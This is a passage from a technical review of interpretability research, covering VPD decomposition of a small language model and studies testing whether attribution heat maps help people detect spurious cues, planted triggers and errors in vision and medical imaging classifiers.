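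VPD was also applied to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights, which is small by current standards but far larger than the toy models. For a given number of active parts, it reproduced the model's output more accurately under standard training than transcoders, which imitate a layer's computation using simple parts that are rarely active. Its components were about as easy to interpret. VPD also found components of the attention layers that span several heads, which an analysis of individual heads would have split up.

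Nobody knows the true mechanisms of this language model, so the comparison can't show whether VPD found them. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that this question assumes such mechanisms exist outside toy models. They did use the components to hand-edit the weights involved in predicting emotions, and the model's behaviour changed as they expected. This is better evidence than a plausible label, because if they had been wrong about what a component does, they would probably have expected a different change.

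## Does attribution help people find faults in vision models?

A faithful heat map doesn't always help people find faults. VGG16, for example, recognises cartons partly by a watermark in Chinese characters. A faithful map would highlight the characters, but an engineer who took them for printing on the box would see nothing wrong. A map that is only roughly faithful can still be useful if it draws someone's attention to the same odd corner in a hundred photographs. To measure usefulness, researchers have to give people a task, such as deciding whether a network is fit for use, and check whether they do it better with the maps than without.

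### Faults that heat maps exposed

A model shows a Clever Hans effect when it gives the right answers for the wrong reasons. The name comes from a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the people around it. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for such effects in models trained without labels, including networks that other developers build on.

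One of these networks, PubMedCLIP, turns medical images into lists of numbers. Kauffmann and colleagues used its output to train a COVID-19 classifier on 535 X-rays from a public COVID-19 collection and 2,597 older X-rays without the disease. The classifier's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. It classified all the older X-rays correctly but wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40% of the negative X-rays from the public collection. They then used BiLRP, a form of relevance propagation that explains why a network represents two images as similar. For pairs of COVID-19 X-rays, BiLRP attributed the similarity to text annotations that appeared in both.

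This fault was partly foreseeable. DeGrave and colleagues had already written about shortcuts in COVID-19 classifiers, and comparing the error rates for the two sources would have shown that something was wrong. The BiLRP map also showed a probable cause, and making it didn't require knowing where each X-ray came from.

In another case, the image network CLIP matched two photographs of garbage trucks by a logo in the corner. This fault was already known in networks trained with labels, but not in CLIP. When Kauffmann and colleagues inserted a logo into every test image, the accuracy of a CLIP-based classifier for eight kinds of truck fell from 85.0% to 80.5%.

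Their third and least expected case was a simple detector of factory defects, which measures how far an image's pixels are from those of sound products. It worked surprisingly well, and its heat maps mostly marked the defects, but they also attributed some of the output to the background. Kauffmann and colleagues then attributed the output to coarse and fine detail separately, and found that the background's share came from fine detail. This suggested that the detector would fail on smoother images. When they switched to resizing software that smooths images, the share of defects the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%, even though image quality had improved.

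### Planted cues

Published cases show that heat maps can reveal a fault, but not how often they miss one. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) therefore planted faults by adding a cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They counted a network as faulty if adding the cue to other images switched more than 85% of its predictions to that class, and as sound if none of the cues switched more than 10%.

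They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. Only one of the two groups knew about the possible cues. The study tested SmoothGrad maps; TCAV, which measures how much the output depends on a concept the user names; and a method that shows the most influential training images. The table gives the median ratings, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

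| Explanation | Sound network, not told of cues | Sound network, told | Faulty network, not told | Faulty network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

SmoothGrad made people slightly more cautious about the faulty network, with a median rating of 3 instead of 4. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so they did not reject the network, even when they knew what to look for. Only TCAV users who knew about the cues rejected it, and TCAV requires someone to name the cue in advance.

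Adebayo and colleagues also measured how closely each map matched an ideal map that marks only the tag, with 1 for a perfect match. On dog photographs with a tag, gradient maps scored 0.71 for the faulty network and 0.76 for the sound one. The tag therefore stood out whether or not the network relied on it, which helps explain the ratings. Some of the sound network's maps that highlight the tag may still be faithful, because a network is defined as sound based only on whether the tag changes its predictions, and the tag could have shifted the logits without changing a prediction.

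If none of the engineer's images contains the tag, no map can highlight it, and the engineer would have to notice that maps of ordinary images look unusual. These maps differed between faulty and sound networks, with a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the four attribution methods. But Woerl and colleagues found that retraining alone can change a map substantially, so a difference is not a sign of a fault, and an engineer rarely has a sound copy for comparison. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more favourable conclusion about some explanation methods, but it also evaluates them using both faulty and sound networks. Bilodeau and colleagues also proved that a complete and linear attribution may not show whether changing a cue would change the output.

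All the attribution methods performed poorly on the blurred background. Adebayo and colleagues also mention a hip-fracture network that relied on the type of scanner, which probably affects the whole image. Heat maps are best suited to faults confined to a particular part of the image.

Combining many maps can make a weak cue easier to see. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) adds up attributions over meaningful segments, such as eyes or a watermark. With this method, a planted watermark began to stand out when about 15% of the training images carried it. The experiment had no human participants, and the method can reveal a cue only if it falls within one of the chosen segments.

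### Comparing heat maps with radiologists

One way to check a heat map in medicine is to see whether it marks where an expert would look. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) compared seven heat-map methods with radiologists on ten findings, such as an enlarged heart or a lung lesion. Two radiologists outlined each finding to set the standard, and a separate group repeated the task to measure how well people agree.

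Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but its overlap with the standard was about a quarter lower than that of the second group of radiologists. Its brightest point landed inside the outline 29.4% less often than the point they chose, and 65.9% less often for lung lesions. The network was excellent at recognising medical devices (AUROC 0.969), but the brightest point fell on the device in only 35.7% of cases.

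These results don't show that Grad-CAM was unfaithful. Suppose a network recognises a collapsed lung by the drain that doctors insert to treat it. A faithful map would expose this serious fault by marking the drain, but would score zero because it missed the radiologists' outline. A method that outlined diseased tissue regardless of what the network used would score perfectly without revealing the fault.

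Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the network or the method caused the gap, but their results suggest that both contributed. The gap was widest for findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places, and Grad-CAM's coarse grid represents such findings poorly. The maps also agreed better with the radiologists when the network was more confident, which suggests that some of the disagreement came from the network.

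### Can a heat map warn of an error at a new hospital?

A doctor using a classifier needs to know whether its latest output is wrong. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on X-rays from one American hospital. They tested each network on X-rays from that hospital, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions, each about one possible finding in one X-ray. When the networks reported a finding, they were wrong 47% to 66% of the time, depending on the network and the site.

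Each map's score was the chest's share of the attribution divided by its share of the image. If the chest fills 60% of the image and receives 90% of the attribution, the score is 1.5. A map that spreads attribution evenly scores 1. If networks make mistakes because they rely on the wrong part of the image, correct reports should have higher scores than false ones.

At the training hospital, this number from the map was almost useless for telling correct reports from false ones, with an AUROC of 0.484 for the convolutional network and 0.524 for the transformer. Each network's confidence, measured as the distance from its score to the decision threshold, did better, at 0.646 and 0.660. In Hanoi, the map number's AUROC rose to 0.618 for the convolutional network, but confidence still did better, at 0.685.

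Chapagai and colleagues also fitted an error detector at the training hospital and applied it elsewhere. Adding the map to measures of confidence did not improve the AUROC by more than 0.011 at any site, and in Hanoi it made the convolutional network's error detector worse. Among reports with equal confidence at the training hospital, those with maps concentrated on the chest were slightly more likely to be false, so the detector learned to rate such reports as more likely to be false. In Hanoi, reports with concentrated maps were more often correct. Keeping only the half of the reports with the highest confidence there reduced the share of false ones from 56.6% to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps reduced it to 50.3%.

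This is probably because something in the chest usually causes a false report, so the map looks as plausible as a correct report's map. Fewer than 3% of the convolutional network's reports had a value below 1. The experiment therefore contained few cases in which the network seemed to rely on a marking outside the chest, the kind of fault people have found with heat maps elsewhere. The measure would also miss the drain in the earlier example, because a drain lies within the chest. No radiologists took part, so a person might still see something in the maps that a single number doesn't capture.

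One of the worst faults in the study could not show up in a heat map. The convolutional network detected 42.4% of cases of edema, or fluid in the lungs, at the training hospital but only 0.8% at Stanford. It still ranked X-rays with edema above others fairly well, but the threshold for reporting a finding no longer suited Stanford. An attribution divides up the score and does not use the threshold. Chapagai and colleagues found the problem by comparing the network's outputs with radiologists' labels.

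### Studies with doctors

Experiments with doctors mostly measure diagnosis, which is only indirectly related to finding faults in a model. An exception is a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues (2023), cited by Chapagai and colleagues, that gave clinicians a systematically biased model. Showing them explanations did not offset the harm the model did to their decisions.

Other results are more favourable but harder to interpret. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with a model's predictions and 82.7% when explanations were added, but individually 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports that Grad-CAM maps raised the accuracy of three radiologists from 96.7% to 99.9%. But the radiologists always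 read the scans without the maps first, so a second look at the same scans could account for some or all of the gain.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Attributions were more often associated with better impressions of the system, while their effect on decisions was less clear. This is worrying when the model is faulty, because a doctor who trusts it more is less likely to question its output.

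### Casper's criticism and the reply to it

Stephen Casper, who works on AI safety, has argued that researchers judge attribution methods by appearance when they should judge them by their usefulness in engineering. Researchers often declare a new method better after looking at a few maps, or report measurements that engineers don't need.

Recent studies still ask people for their impressions. In *AIM* (2025), 107 people compared maps from an ordinary network and a modified one, and chose the modified network's map 70.7% of the time. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether a map made them trust the classification. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) asked which heat map gave the clearest and most accurate explanation, though it also had people identify objects from the highlighted region alone. None of these questions tests whether someone can find a fault.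 *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a thesis, describes a more informative experiment with 1,150 participants. Some of them saw maps computed from the picture alone, which contain no information about the network. Comparing them with people who saw real attributions separates the value of the attribution from the appeal of having a map.

Casper and his coauthors ran a test closer to engineering, using networks trained to react to a planted trigger. They measured the average pixel difference between each map and an ideal map marking only the trigger. Of 16 attribution methods, only occlusion consistently beat a blank map. The measure is harsh, as Casper partly concedes. If the trigger covers 4% of the image, a blank map has an error of 0.04. A map with the value 1 on the trigger and 0.05 everywhere else has an error of 0.048, so it scores worse than the blank map even though anyone could see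 the trigger in it.

His more basic objection is that an attribution describes only the images someone already has, so it can't show how the network will behave on very different ones. An engineer might learn just as much from the test images the network gets wrong. A user study by Nguyen and colleagues, which Adebayo and colleagues cite, lends this some support. It found that attribution maps were no more effective than showing people the most similar training images.

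Researchers who defend heat maps reply that maps should be used to suggest hypotheses, which experiments then test. Atrey and colleagues recommended this for Atari agents, and Kauffmann and colleagues did it with the truck logos and the resizing software. Used this way, a map can be wrong fairly often without doing much harm. If it highlights a hospital tag, an engineer can paste the tag onto other images and count how many predictions change. This test would quickly expose the false alarms in the planted-cue experiments. However, this approach misses cues that the maps don't highlight, because nobody thinks to test them.

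Two audit methods from 2026 include the experiment in their procedure. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) divides a trained network's internal activity into directions, uses gradients to find those that may represent a misleading cue, then suppresses them. On two standard test sets, this substantially improved accuracy for the group of images on which the network did worst. The method needed no labels for the cues, but researchers already knew what the cues in those test sets were. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) sorts images by where the shortcut seems to lie, then examines whether the maps can guide changes to the images at test time. It builds on a method that compares the network with another trained to recognise a sensitive attribute, so an auditor must still choose which attribute to suspect.

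Testing hypotheses by experiment addresses the complaint about appearance, but it doesn't show whether the heat map was needed. For the COVID-19 classifier, error rates by source would have shown that something was wrong without one. The defect detector is a better argument for attribution. All its original test images had been resized with the same software, so its mistakes on them would probably not have revealed how much it depended on fine detail.
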